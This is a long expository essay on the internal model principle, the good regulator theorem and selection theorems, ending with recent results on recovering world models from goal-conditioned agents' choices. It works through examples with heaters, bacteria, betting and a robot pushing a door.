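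The oscillator's frequency has to match the disturbance's exactly. If the true frequency is 10 per cent higher, a swing of 0.23 remains. An integrator doesn't have this problem, because a constant disturbance has no frequency to match. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) examines how far engineers can relax the requirement for exact calibration without violating the principle.

In nonlinear plants, a copy of the signal source may not be enough. Suppose that dy/dt = −y³ + u and y has to follow sin t. The required input is cos t + sin³ t. Since sin³ t = (3 sin t − sin 3t)/4, the plant's cubic term means that the controller must also generate a signal at three times the target's frequency. Bin and colleagues credit Huang and Lin with recognising that a nonlinear controller's internal model must reproduce the solution of equations involving both the plant and the signals. According to *The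 Algorithmic Regulator*, no complete nonlinear version with the same guarantees is generally available. Sontag describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

### Integral feedback in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food by sensing changes in the concentration of attractive chemicals. A rise in concentration changes the activity of the enzymes that control its motors, but this activity returns to its old level if the concentration then stays constant. Biologists call this perfect adaptation. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that it results from integral feedback.

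Sontag identifies the integrator in a published model of the process. Let A be the enzymes' activity, A₀ its resting level and B the total concentration of receptors, bound and unbound. When the attractant binds to a receptor, the cell loses one unbound receptor and gains one bound one. The binding therefore has no direct effect on the total, and the equations reduce to

dB/dt = A₀ − A.

This is the heater's rule with activity in place of temperature. B stops changing only when A has returned to A₀, whatever the new concentration is.

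More generally, a cell can integrate an error if its output drives the production of a molecule that breaks down at a fixed rate, however much of it there is. This can happen when the enzyme that destroys the molecule is working at full capacity. The amount of the molecule then stays constant at only one level of output. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, adaptation lets *E. coli* sense nutrients over a wide range of concentrations without saturating its response.

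Unlike most engineered controllers, a bacterium has to respond to a change in concentration before it adapts. A car's cruise control, for example, would ideally keep the car's speed so steady that a hill had no effect. Sontag used this difference to prove a version of the internal model principle that suits biology better. Francis and Wonham's robustness condition would require a bacterium to adapt perfectly even if arbitrary direct connections ran from the attractant to its motors, which is hard to check in an experiment. Sontag's version instead requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the input. Under some technical conditions, it follows that the system must contain a part, driven by the output, that can generate every signal to which the system adapts.

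A biologist who observes perfect adaptation to constant concentrations therefore has a reason to look for an integrator. But an integrator is a model only of constancy, with no information about where the food is or how its concentration varies from place to place.

### Wonham's abstract version

Wonham (1976) restated the principle without differential equations, for systems that move from state to state in discrete steps. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a short version that needs only sets and functions. Let x be the joint state of the environment, the plant and the controller. Let α(x) be the next joint state and γ(x) the controller's part of x. K is the set of good states, in which the error is zero. The theorem has three main conditions:

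- From any starting state, the joint system eventually enters a set L of good states and never leaves it.
- While the state is in K, the controller runs by itself. If two states in K have the same controller state, their next controller states are also the same.
- Any two different states in L lead, sooner or later, to different controller states. Wonham calls this detectability.

The conclusion is that the controller has its own rule of change, α_C, such that

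α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K,

and that γ is one-to-one on L. Anyone who knows the controller's state can then work out the state of everything else, and can follow how it changes by watching the controller alone.

Ashby's heated room illustrates this if its weather repeats a cycle of hard frost, cool day and mild day. Suppose a timer moves the heater from high to low to off and back to high, one step a day, and an error signal stops the timer for a day whenever the room is not at 20 degrees. If the heater starts at "low" in a frost, the timer stops for one day, and if it starts at "off", the timer stops for two. From then on the room stays at 20 degrees and the timer runs without any signal from outside. L contains the three correct pairs of weather and setting, each setting goes with one kind of weather, and the timer's cycle matches the weather's.

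The proof defines α_C at a controller state by taking any good state x that contains it, moving the whole system forward one step and reading off the controller's new state. The choice of x doesn't matter, because the controller runs by itself in K. The proof then shows that different states in L have different controller states. If two of them had the same controller state, their next controller states would also be the same, and both joint states would still be in L, so the argument would apply again at every later step. The controller's history would be identical from both starting points, which detectability rules out.

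This result is stronger than the 1970 theorem because the equation for α_C also connects each state with the next. The abstract version also handles the door nailed shut better. A door that never moves has the same history in all weathers, so detectability fails unless all the weathers count as a single state. The door is then trivially a model of something with only one state.

A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood's explanation of the abstract version, objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion, because if the controller's state determines its whole future, and that future identifies the joint state, then its present state must identify the joint state too. Harwood agreed that this sounded about right, and added that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet these conditions when they are working properly.

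Wonham supports that claim with a second result, which derives the controller's independence from robustness. He assumes that the parameters of the environment and the plant can vary so widely that, for a fixed controller state, the environment and the plant could be in any of their possible states. If regulation remains perfect throughout, the controller's next state can depend only on its present one. Wonham calls the assumption of wide variation crucial, and it requires much more variation than a slight drift in a heater's power.

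### Rocks, springs and clocks

Thobani argues that the principle's definition of a model is still too permissive. He imagines a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave throws the rock far up the beach if it is high or drags it down to the seabed if it is low, and the rock stays there. The rock's radiation serves as a clock. High waves come at even times if the rock is on the beach and at odd times if it is on the seabed, so the rock's location and clock together determine which wave is arriving. One can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups that match the waves one-to-one and alternate as they do. The rock thus contains a model of the waves under the principle's definition, although it does nothing with that model.

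Thobani argues that a person could not use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock never repeats a state. Each group would therefore be an infinitely long list, and in general one could sort the states only by already knowing the waves. This argument is weak for this rock if one can read the time from its clock, because one can then sort the states by whether the time is even or odd. It is more convincing for complicated waves. In either case, the rock itself makes no use of the match, so it fails Thobani's test for a genuine model.

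His other example is the suspension spring of a bicycle, whose length matches the height of the ground under the front wheel. He argues that it meets all the principle's conditions and its definition of a model. But the match exists only because the ground constantly presses on the spring, so the spring can't be used to simulate the ground ahead. One could exclude the spring by requiring that the environment have no effect on the controller once regulation is perfect. The rock would still meet this requirement, since later waves never reach it.

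Harwood gives a similar example with two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Their states match perfectly, so each is a model of the other by the principle's definition. But if someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock, the one in Aberystwyth doesn't change. Harwood expects an agent's world model to change when the world does.

Wonham's 2018 conditions exclude the rock and the clocks because they require the joint system to reach its good states from any starting point. Two clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart, and if someone moved the rock from the beach to the seabed, nothing would bring it back into step with the waves. The heater's timer does recover, because the error signal stops it until it matches the weather. The 1976 version, as Harwood presents it, requires only that the system stay in its good states once it is in them, so the clocks satisfy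 it. The examples are therefore stronger objections to the definition of a model than to the 2018 theorem, though the spring remains a problem for both.

### Why the principle doesn't show that optimisers contain world models

Harwood studied the principle because he hoped to turn it into a selection theorem, a proof that anything that performs well enough must have a certain structure. He wanted to show that any successful optimiser contains a world model. He accepts the principle's proof, and he prefers its notion of a model to the 1970 one because the controller also matches how the environment changes. But he lists seven changes the principle would need. One is a causal link between the world and the model, which the two clocks lack. Another is stricter conditions, and he uses Thobani's rock to show how little the present ones exclude.

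Two more of his changes concern the controller's independence. Harwood wants the principle to cover controllers that don't run by themselves, because many successful controllers keep responding to observations even when they are working well, and their error becomes small without ever reaching zero. He also wants it to allow randomness, because if the weather in the heated room sometimes repeated a day at random, no timer could stay in step with it unaided. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also regard the controller's independence as a strong assumption. To keep a noisy system within a margin of error, a controller must react to the noise even while the system is inside the margin.

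Harwood's remaining objections concern what the controller does. The match between controller and environment holds only in good states. In the heated room, the setting "low" indicates a cool day once the timer is in step, but before then it may occur in a frost. An agent that has to get from a bad situation to a good one needs information about the bad one, and the principle doesn't guarantee that the controller has any. The principle also doesn't include degrees of success or describe how a controller improves matters. The controller's actions don't appear separately but are part of α, which could equally describe a controller that has no effect.

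Some of these gaps matter less to an engineer, who already knows that the controller acts on the plant and wants to know what the controller should contain. But they matter a great deal to someone trying to infer an unknown agent's internal structure from its success. High performance alone doesn't imply that the agent runs by itself in good states, and without that condition the proof fails at its first step.

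### A Bayesian reading

Cognitive scientists often describe an internal model as a set of beliefs that the brain updates by Bayes' rule. Baltieri and colleagues asked whether such models are formally connected to those of control theory. For systems that run by themselves, they define a model as a map from the states of one system onto the states of another that preserves the way states follow each other. The map doesn't have to be one-to-one.

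They first prove that, under perfect regulation, a controller that runs by itself in good states models the whole joint system, including the plant and the controller itself. Showing that it models the environment alone requires a further assumption, which they find hard to motivate, that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else. Suppose the heated room has two identical heaters, and whichever comes on first stays in use. A frost can then occur with either heater set to high. The room stays at 20 degrees, but the weather no longer determines the controller's state.

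Baltieri and colleagues then read the map backwards, interpreting the set of possible system states that corresponds to each controller state as a belief. Suppose the weather follows a six-day cycle, with frost on days 1 and 4, cool weather on days 2 and 5, and mild weather on days 3 and 6. When the heater's timer is at "high", the belief is that it is day 1 or day 4. When the timer moves to "low", the belief becomes day 2 or day 5. They prove that such changes are always consistent with Bayesian filtering, the procedure for updating beliefs about something that changes over time. Their version lists possibilities without giving them probabilities.

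It is a very limited kind of Bayesian reasoning, because observations don't affect the beliefs. If snow fell only on day 1, a person who saw snow could rule out day 4, but the timer has no state that corresponds to "day 1". The beliefs also never overlap, since each day belongs to only one setting. A person might believe at one time that it is day 1 or 2, and at another that it is day 2 or 3, but no single map from days to settings can represent both beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that Bayesian filtering provides a more general notion of a model than the internal model principle does.

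## When must a regulator store a model?

Harwood wanted a proof that successful agents contain world models, and the internal model principle did not give him one. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, had approached the problem in 2021 by asking what a regulator must remember if it receives information before it knows which task it will face. He proved that, under four conditions, its memory must match the posterior over the system's states.

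### Selection theorems

Wentworth regards his result as a selection theorem. He introduced the term in *Selection Theorems* (2021) for a result about what kind of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit will favour in a broad class of environments. If such a theorem describes only the best possible agents, a separate argument must show that the selection process produces agents close to the best.

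The Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers, is a simple example. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a gambler can bet on heads repeatedly at even odds. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but it almost always ends in ruin. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler stakes a fifth of it each time, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Where these conditions hold, the gamblers who come to own most of the money will therefore be those who bet as if they wanted a high logarithm of wealth. Wentworth points out in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) that this doesn't give anyone a reason to want it.

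Wentworth's interest in such theorems began with bacteria and stock markets. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, he explains that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of its surroundings, but their equations for it contain chemical concentrations and feedback loops, with nothing labelled as a model. He wanted a way to get from the equations to the model. He learned to check a theorem's assumptions by studying markets. According to the coherence theorems, a trader whom nobody can exploit for a sure gain acts as if maximising expected utility. Stock markets are very hard to exploit, so he looked for a market's utility function. He found that even an ideal market need not have one, because the prices at which it will trade depend on which members have grown rich along the way. The coherence theorems assume that preferences don't depend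 on history in this way.

### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

The programme's most ambitious goal is to solve the agent-like structure problem. The reference page *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system which behaves like an agent probably also has the structure of one, and traces it to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth takes the behaviour to be robustly steering distant parts of the world into a small range of states, and the structure to be a world model and a search process. The world model is a distinct part that takes in observations and can answer queries. The search process takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. Both parts can interact with the rest of the system only through these inputs and outputs.

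The computer that predicts the heated room's temperature at each setting might qualify, but the card that lists three settings would not, even though the two controllers behave identically. Wentworth therefore gives the good regulator theorem and the coherence theorems "zero credit" as solutions. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof. Two years later, Altair (2024) wrote in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that there was still no theorem or even a conjecture, because nobody had defined the main terms.

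One obstacle is that a table with a row for every possible history of observations can reproduce any behaviour over a limited period, without a world model or any searching. But even with only two possible observations a day, the table needs over a billion rows for the thirtieth day alone. Altair therefore suggests limiting the length of an agent's description, which would exclude large tables and leave more compact ways of producing the same behaviour. The range of environments also has to be wide, because an agent that only faces mazes without loops can succeed without a world model by following the left-hand wall.

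Alex Flint raised a different difficulty in the comments on Wentworth's essay. Suppose that a program repeatedly draws a batch of possible world models, scores each by how well it fits the data, adjusts its plan slightly to suit the better-scoring models, and then discards the batch. Flint argued that the plan should converge on the one that an agent with a single, explicit world model would choose, though with more computation. The program's memory never contains a model that represents its overall beliefs. If he is right, good performance alone cannot guarantee a separate world model, and a theorem would also have to assume something about efficiency. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

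Wentworth's 2021 theorem includes an efficiency assumption but deals with a much smaller problem. It concerns only the world model, and the regulator makes just one decision. He reached it in three steps.

### From the state to the posterior

The first step is to give the regulator an input X in place of the state S. The 1970 proof then works only if X determines S exactly.

The second step deals with inputs that leave some doubt about S. Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. If u(r, s) is the average utility of response r in state s, the expected utility of r after input x is

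U(r|x) = Σ P(s|x) u(r, s),

where the sum runs over all states. The input appears in this formula only through the posterior, P(s|x). Two inputs with the same posterior therefore pose exactly the same problem, and whatever is optimal after one is optimal after the other.

Suppose a forecaster sends one of four equally likely signals each morning about the next day's weather. The chance of rain is 0.2 after signals 1 and 2, 0.6 after signal 3, and 0.9 after signal 4. A bookmaker sells a ticket for £0.50 that pays £1 if it rains. If the chance of rain is p, the expected profit from buying a ticket is p − 0.5 pounds, so the best policy is to buy only after signals 3 and 4. The buyer, who is the regulator in this example, has no reason to treat signal 1 differently from signal 2.

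If the ticket cost 20p, buying and declining would both have an expected profit of zero after either signal, so a regulator that bought after signal 1 and declined after signal 2 would still be optimal. Wentworth excludes such a regulator as unnecessarily complex, just as Conant and Ashby excluded a coin toss between equally good responses. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function of the posterior.

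This result covers the regulator whose sensor is wrong one time in ten, even though that regulator isn't a "model" of the state by the 1970 definition. Its response follows from the posterior probability of a given state, which is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the reading. But the result is a claim about behaviour, because a regulator that follows a list of responses to signals need never calculate a probability.

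### The same result for entropy

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the second step also holds for a regulator that minimises the entropy of the outcome. Expected utility is a sum over inputs, so a regulator can choose the best response to each input separately. Entropy isn't such a sum, so the best response to one input can depend on how likely the others are. In the house with the weak heater, for example, the best setting on a cool day depended on how common frosts were.

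Harwood settled the question in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Suppose that after some input x the regulator sometimes plays r and sometimes r′. Hold the rest of its policy fixed, and let q be the share of these cases in which it plays r. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture,

P(Z) = qA + (1 − q)B,

where A is the distribution that would result if the regulator played r in all of these cases, and B the distribution if it played r′ in all of them. There are four possibilities:

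- If A has the lower entropy, the regulator does best by always playing r.
- If B has the lower entropy, it does best by always playing r′.
- If A and B have equal entropy but differ, either one is better than any mixture, because a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than their average.
- If A and B are the same, mixing makes no difference, and the requirement of simplicity rules it out.

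The response is therefore a function of x. Harwood then uses concavity again to show that it depends only on the posterior. Suppose that two inputs have the same posterior but the regulator plays r after one and r′ after the other. A given response leads to the same distribution of outcomes after both inputs, so P(Z) is a mixture of the distribution that would result from playing r after both and the one that would result from playing r′ after both. If these two distributions differ, at least one has lower entropy than the mixture. If they are the same, responding differently to the two inputs is unnecessary complexity.

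For example, suppose a forecaster describes the same conditions as "breezy" on half of all days and as "a light wind" on the others. The room is equally likely to reach 18 or 19 degrees with the heater on low, and 20 or 21 with it on high. A regulator that chooses low after "breezy" and high after "a light wind" produces four equally likely temperatures, or 2 bits of entropy. If it chooses the same setting after both, the entropy is 1 bit.

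The interaction that worried Wentworth therefore affects which response goes with each posterior, but the response still depends only on the posterior. If some inputs become more or less frequent, a regulator that minimises entropy may have to change its response to other inputs, while one that maximises expected utility need not. Harwood's version, like Wentworth's second step, is purely behavioural.

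### A memory that has to serve several tasks

Wentworth's third step separates when the regulator observes the world from when it acts. The regulator first receives an input X, stores a summary of it, M, and loses access to X. A second input, Y, then reveals the task but gives no further information about the system. The regulator chooses its response using only M and Y. In the betting example, the signal comes in the morning and the bookmaker announces the price in the evening.

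If M is to match the posterior, four conditions have to hold:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one part, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so M contains as little as optimal decisions allow.
4. The later input can select from a rich set of tasks. For any two inputs X that lead to different posteriors, there is some Y for which the optimal responses differ.

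The first half of the proof shows that the memory of an optimal regulator determines the posterior. Suppose that two values of X lead to different posteriors but the regulator stores the same M after both. By the fourth condition, there is a task for which no response is optimal in both cases. Because M and Y are the same in both cases, the regulator must respond in the same way, so it falls short of the optimum in at least one of them. This contradicts the first condition.

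The second half shows that M contains nothing else. Let π stand for the posterior and measure the size of the memory by its entropy. Because M determines π,

H(M) = H(π) + H(M|π).

By the second step, a regulator that stored only π could respond optimally to every task, and its memory would have entropy H(π). The smallest possible memory must therefore have H(M|π) = 0, so π determines M. M also determines π, so there is exactly one memory state for each posterior.

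Wentworth simplified his proof by assuming a single optimal strategy. The argument above allows for ties, but only because the fourth condition is read strictly, as requiring a task for which the two posteriors have no optimal response in common. If they had one in common for every task, the regulator could use it each time and would not need memory to tell the posteriors apart.

In the betting example, suppose the bookmaker may charge either 50p or 75p:

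| Signal | Chance of rain | At 50p | At 75p | Memory if the price is always 50p | Memory if either price may come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | decline | decline | a | a |
| 2 | 0.2 | decline | decline | a | a |
| 3 | 0.6 | buy | decline | b | b |
| 4 | 0.9 | buy | buy | b | c |

If the price is always 50p, the regulator has to remember only whether the signal was one of the last two, 3 or 4. Each case occurs half the time, so M has an entropy of 1 bit. If the price can also be 75p, the regulator must also distinguish signal 3 from signal 4. The three memory states then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so M has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Storing the signal itself would take 2 bits.

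These two prices are enough to separate the three posteriors, so the theorem applies. Adding a third price would not increase the memory the regulator needs, because the best response to signals 1 and 2 is the same at any price. The regulator would need to distinguish them only if it might face a different kind of bet. For example, signal 1 might suggest a strong wind and signal 2 a calm day. If the bookmaker sometimes sold tickets on the wind, the state S would have to include the wind, and the two signals would no longer have the same posterior.

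### How demanding are the conditions?

A regulator that plays almost optimally may store much less than the posterior. Suppose that the two prices are equally common. The average daily profit then depends on the memory as follows:

| What the regulator remembers | Entropy of M | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0p |
| Whether the signal was 4 | 0.81 bits | 6.9p |
| Whether the signal was 3 or 4 | 1 bit | 6.3p |
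| The posterior | 1.5 bits | 8.1p |
| The signal | 2 bits | 8.1p |

The regulator in the second row earns 85 per cent of the maximum, although its memory doesn't distinguish a 20 per cent chance of rain from a 60 per cent chance. If each bit of memory costs more than about 2p a day, this regulator nets more money than the one that stores the posterior. The theorem ranks any gain in performance, however small, above any saving in memory, which few real selection processes would do. Later theorems relax this requirement. For example, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that a nearly optimal agent's memory must separate two environments if they require clearly different actions in the same situation.

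The requirement of a small memory excludes regulators that store too much. Without it, only the first half of the proof holds, so M determines the posterior but may also contain anything else. A regulator that stored every signal it received would meet that description, but few people would call its record a model.

The proof also depends on how size is measured. An entropy of 1.5 bits is the average length of a good code, such as 0 for state a, 10 for b and 11 for c. A device with a fixed number of on-off switches needs two to represent three states, and two switches can also hold the signal. If size is measured by the number of switches, storing the signal takes no more space than storing the posterior, and the second half of the proof fails.

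The requirement for a rich set of tasks is probably the hardest to meet. Bets at n different prices can divide the possible chances of rain into at most n + 1 groups, so no finite list of prices could separate every probability between 0 and 1. A regulator with only one task, such as a thermostat, may as well choose its response as soon as X arrives and store only that response. At a fixed price of 50p, the one bit in memory could mean "buy" or "decline".

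### What the memory contains

With several tasks, the memory can still be read as storing a plan rather than a belief. The memory states a, b and c correspond to chances of rain of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, but they correspond equally well to three plans: never buy, buy only at 50p, and buy at either price. If the set of tasks is rich enough, each posterior has its own optimal plan, so the theorem does not show whether a regulator stores a belief or a plan.

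*Some Existing Selection Theorems* goes further than the proof here by concluding that the system's internal structure includes "an explicit Bayesian world model". The proof shows that there is one label for each posterior, but not that the labels contain probabilities or that the regulator could calculate with them. Suppose two regulators satisfy the theorem, one storing the number 0.6 and the other storing the letter b and looking up its response on a card with two columns. If the bookmaker then introduces a price of 30p, the first can compare 0.6 with 0.3 and buy, but the second has no entry for the new price.

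A commenter who extended the theorem in *Natural Abstraction* (2023) made the related objection that M alone doesn't reveal the posterior, because many systems can lead to the same optimal M. For instance, if the chances of rain were 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the regulator would store the same three letters after the same signals. The commenter argued that one can recover the posterior from M together with the regulator's optimal strategy, so the whole regulator encodes the posterior.

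Even that requires enough tasks. Here the strategy is also the same for both sets of chances, and an observer could infer only that b stands for a chance between 0.5 and 0.75. If the regulator faced a ticket at every whole number of pence, the highest price it would pay after each signal would reveal the chance of rain to within a penny. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves general versions of both points: an agent's choices between even bets do not always reveal its predictive probabilities, but its choices at many thresholds do.

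M also leaves out anything that stays the same from day to day. The regulator's response depends on the fact that a ticket pays £1 if it rains, but this fact never varies with X, so it can be part of the rule that turns M and Y into a response. In a more complicated world, the same would be true of the laws governing how the system reacts to each response. M is therefore closer to an estimate of the present situation than to a model of how the world works. If "world model" means information that can be used to predict the environment's behaviour, the theorem supplies only part of one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measure only how much information about the environment an optimal policy contains, leaving aside the form that a model takes.

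The theorem also assumes where M is located. Wentworth acknowledges in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* that he assumes how the agent's parts are connected, and that the theorem then justifies calling one of them the model. Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one makes a claim about the regulator's structure, but only for a regulator that already has a separate memory through which all the earlier information must pass. Flint's program has no separate part that holds its overall beliefs, so one would have to show that the theorem's diagram fits the program before applying the theorem to it.

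### Is the theorem a corollary?

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that the result is "obviously just a corollary of the minimal map theorem". By that theorem, which Wentworth had also written about, the probability distribution P(Q|X) is the smallest summary of data X that keeps all the information in X about a question Q.

If a summary M keeps all of X's information about Q, then X adds nothing once M is known, so P(Q|M) equals P(Q|X). Anyone who has M can therefore work out P(Q|X), so M contains at least as much information as that distribution. Statisticians would call P(Q|X) a minimal sufficient statistic. In the betting example, Q is whether it will rain, and the smallest complete summary of the four signals has three values, as in Wentworth's theorem.

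Wentworth replied that he fully endorsed the student's view of the original good regulator theorem and "at least somewhat" endorsed it for his own version. His essay had itself appealed to the minimal map theorem. But that theorem assumes that the summary keeps all the information about the state, whereas in his theorem this follows from optimal performance on a rich set of tasks. That step takes only a few lines, but it provides the link a selection theorem needs between what a regulator does and what it remembers.

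The student also argued that these theorems are compatible with model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions are worth taking without learning to predict what will happen next. At a fixed price of 50p, such a program could find by trial and error that buying pays after signals 3 and 4, which is all the information it needs for that task. In the student's view, a regulator only has to model what affects the outcome's utility, and a good estimate of that utility is often enough. This is consistent with Wentworth's fourth condition, because the variety of possible tasks forces the regulator to keep more information.

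### What follows for neural networks?

Some readers drew much larger conclusions. One commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* thought it implied that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments", and urged Wentworth to turn the essay into a citable paper. Another commenter took X to be the training data, M the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and Y a new example for the network to classify. The network no longer has the training data when the new example arrives, so whatever it learned must be in the weights.

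Wentworth agreed with the general outline. He expected the theorem to fit most designs in practice, but said that applying it to a particular network would take careful work because designs differ in which parts count as the system, the memory and the two inputs. He had no plans to write the paper himself.

The diagram may fit, but most of the conditions don't. Training rarely produces a network that is exactly optimal. A network's size limits how much its weights can store, but ordinary training doesn't penalise each stored bit, so a large network may memorise many individual examples that a minimal memory would discard. The first commenter conceded that the fourth condition might not strictly hold either, and proposed the weaker claim that, as training continues, the network will come to store the information that has mattered to its performance so far. This claim is plausible and resembles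 the first half of the proof, but the proof doesn't establish it. The proof applies only to a regulator that already performs perfectly, and doesn't estimate how much a nearly perfect one must store.

A more modest suggestion in the same discussion was to use the theorem to guide the search for models. A researcher could look for the part of a system that persists between the first input and the second, and check whether its states match the posteriors that the first input supports. In the betting example, the researcher would check whether the memory is the same after signals 1 and 2 and different after 3 and 4. A mismatch would show that the system fails at least one of the four conditions or that the researcher has misidentified its memory.

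## Can a world model be recovered from an agent's choices?

Wentworth's theorem applies only to a regulator with a separate memory, so a researcher has to find that memory before using the theorem. More recent work treats the agent as a black box and studies what an observer could learn about the environment from the agent's choices. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt started this work with *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when someone interferes with its surroundings, for example by fixing one variable at a new value. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a version with two-valued variables, in which an observer knows the agent's utility function and can query its policy without limit. If the agent's regret stays small under a family of interventions, the observer can reconstruct an approximate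 causal model, a record of which variables influence which others and how strongly. This result doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model.

### Agents that accept many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the agent's goals instead. It studies goal-conditioned agents, whose policy takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A delivery robot that accepts instructions is goal-conditioned, unlike a thermostat with one fixed setting.

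The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P_ss′(a), and these transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of all the transition probabilities with bounded error. It therefore contains information about how the world works, which the memory in Wentworth's theorem could leave out.

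The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can also specify actions, and they can be combined into sequences or alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot does better to look for the engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

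Real agents are rarely optimal, so Richens and colleagues allow for some regret, which they define as

δ = 1 − (the agent's chance of success) / (the best possible chance).

If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a regret of 0.1 achieves it 45 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret is at most δ for every goal up to some depth n. It also requires the agent's policy to be deterministic, but assumes nothing else about how the agent works or was trained.

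### A bet on a swing door

The proof uses either-or goals that make the agent bet on how often a transition occurs. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to either beep or flash a light, then push the door ten times. If the robot beeps, it succeeds only if the door opens at most r times, and if it flashes, only if the door opens more than r times.

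The robot can always get back to the door and has no deadline, so walking around the building adds no risk. Its chance of success depends only on the first signal and on the door:

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | beep |

The observer sets the goal for each r in turn and notes the first signal. An optimal robot flashes for every r up to 6 and beeps from 7 onwards, because 7 is the median number of openings. From this switch, the observer can infer that the chance of the door opening is between about 0.645 and 0.741. With a hundred pushes, the switch would come at 70 and narrow the range to 0.694 to 0.704. The observer never has to watch the robot push the door. The observer obtains the whole transition function by repeating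 the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

The procedure still works if the robot makes mistakes. Beeping when r is 6 gives 0.35/0.65, or 54 per cent, of the best chance, a regret of 0.46. Flashing when r is 7 gives a regret of 0.38. A robot whose regret never exceeds 0.3 therefore has to switch in exactly the right place. A robot whose regret may reach 0.5 can make either of these mistakes, but not a mistake at 5 or 8, where the regret would be 0.82, so the observer gets a wider range for the door's probability.

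### How accurate is the recovered model?

For an agent whose regret is at most δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, the observer can find an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.7, the guaranteed error is as follows:

| Greatest depth (n) | Greatest regret (δ) | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
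| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.065 |

The last row describes an agent whose success rate may be as low as a tenth of the best possible. Its choices still give a fairly close estimate of the probability, because on very deep goals the wrong bet is often almost certain to fail, and an agent that made such a bet would fall below even a tenth of the best rate.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, n is 50 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent of limited ability may therefore know nothing about a door that opens once in a hundred pushes. Richens and colleagues expect such agents to have sparse models that mainly cover common transitions.

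When n is 1, the bound gives no information. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent that behaves optimally whenever it has to reach a goal state on the very next step places no useful limit on any single transition probability, so the problem is not just a weakness of their method. For instance, if a robot always takes the left-hand corridor to reach the kitchen in one step, we can infer only that the left-hand corridor is at least as likely to work as the right-hand one. The chances could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01.

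### Testing agents that break the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to only a few states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and made them more capable by lengthening the records. For each length, they trained ten agents, each on different records.

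At every length and depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case regret was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure nevertheless recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The researchers measured an agent's ability by the greatest depth at which its average regret was at most 0.04. The average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of this depth, as in the theorem's bound. It was also lower for agents with a lower average regret on goals of depth 50.

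The experiment therefore suggested that low average regret might be enough, though the proof needed a worst-case limit. It covered only a small artificial environment. Even there, the observer needs 100,000 answers for a complete set of bets, with 50 bets for each of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state.

### What the policy leaves open

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only fully observed environments. They also write that it shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model, for example to plan. The robot might follow a printed list, flashing for r up to 6 and beeping from 7 onwards. An observer could work out the door's probability from the list, although the robot only looks up its next signal.

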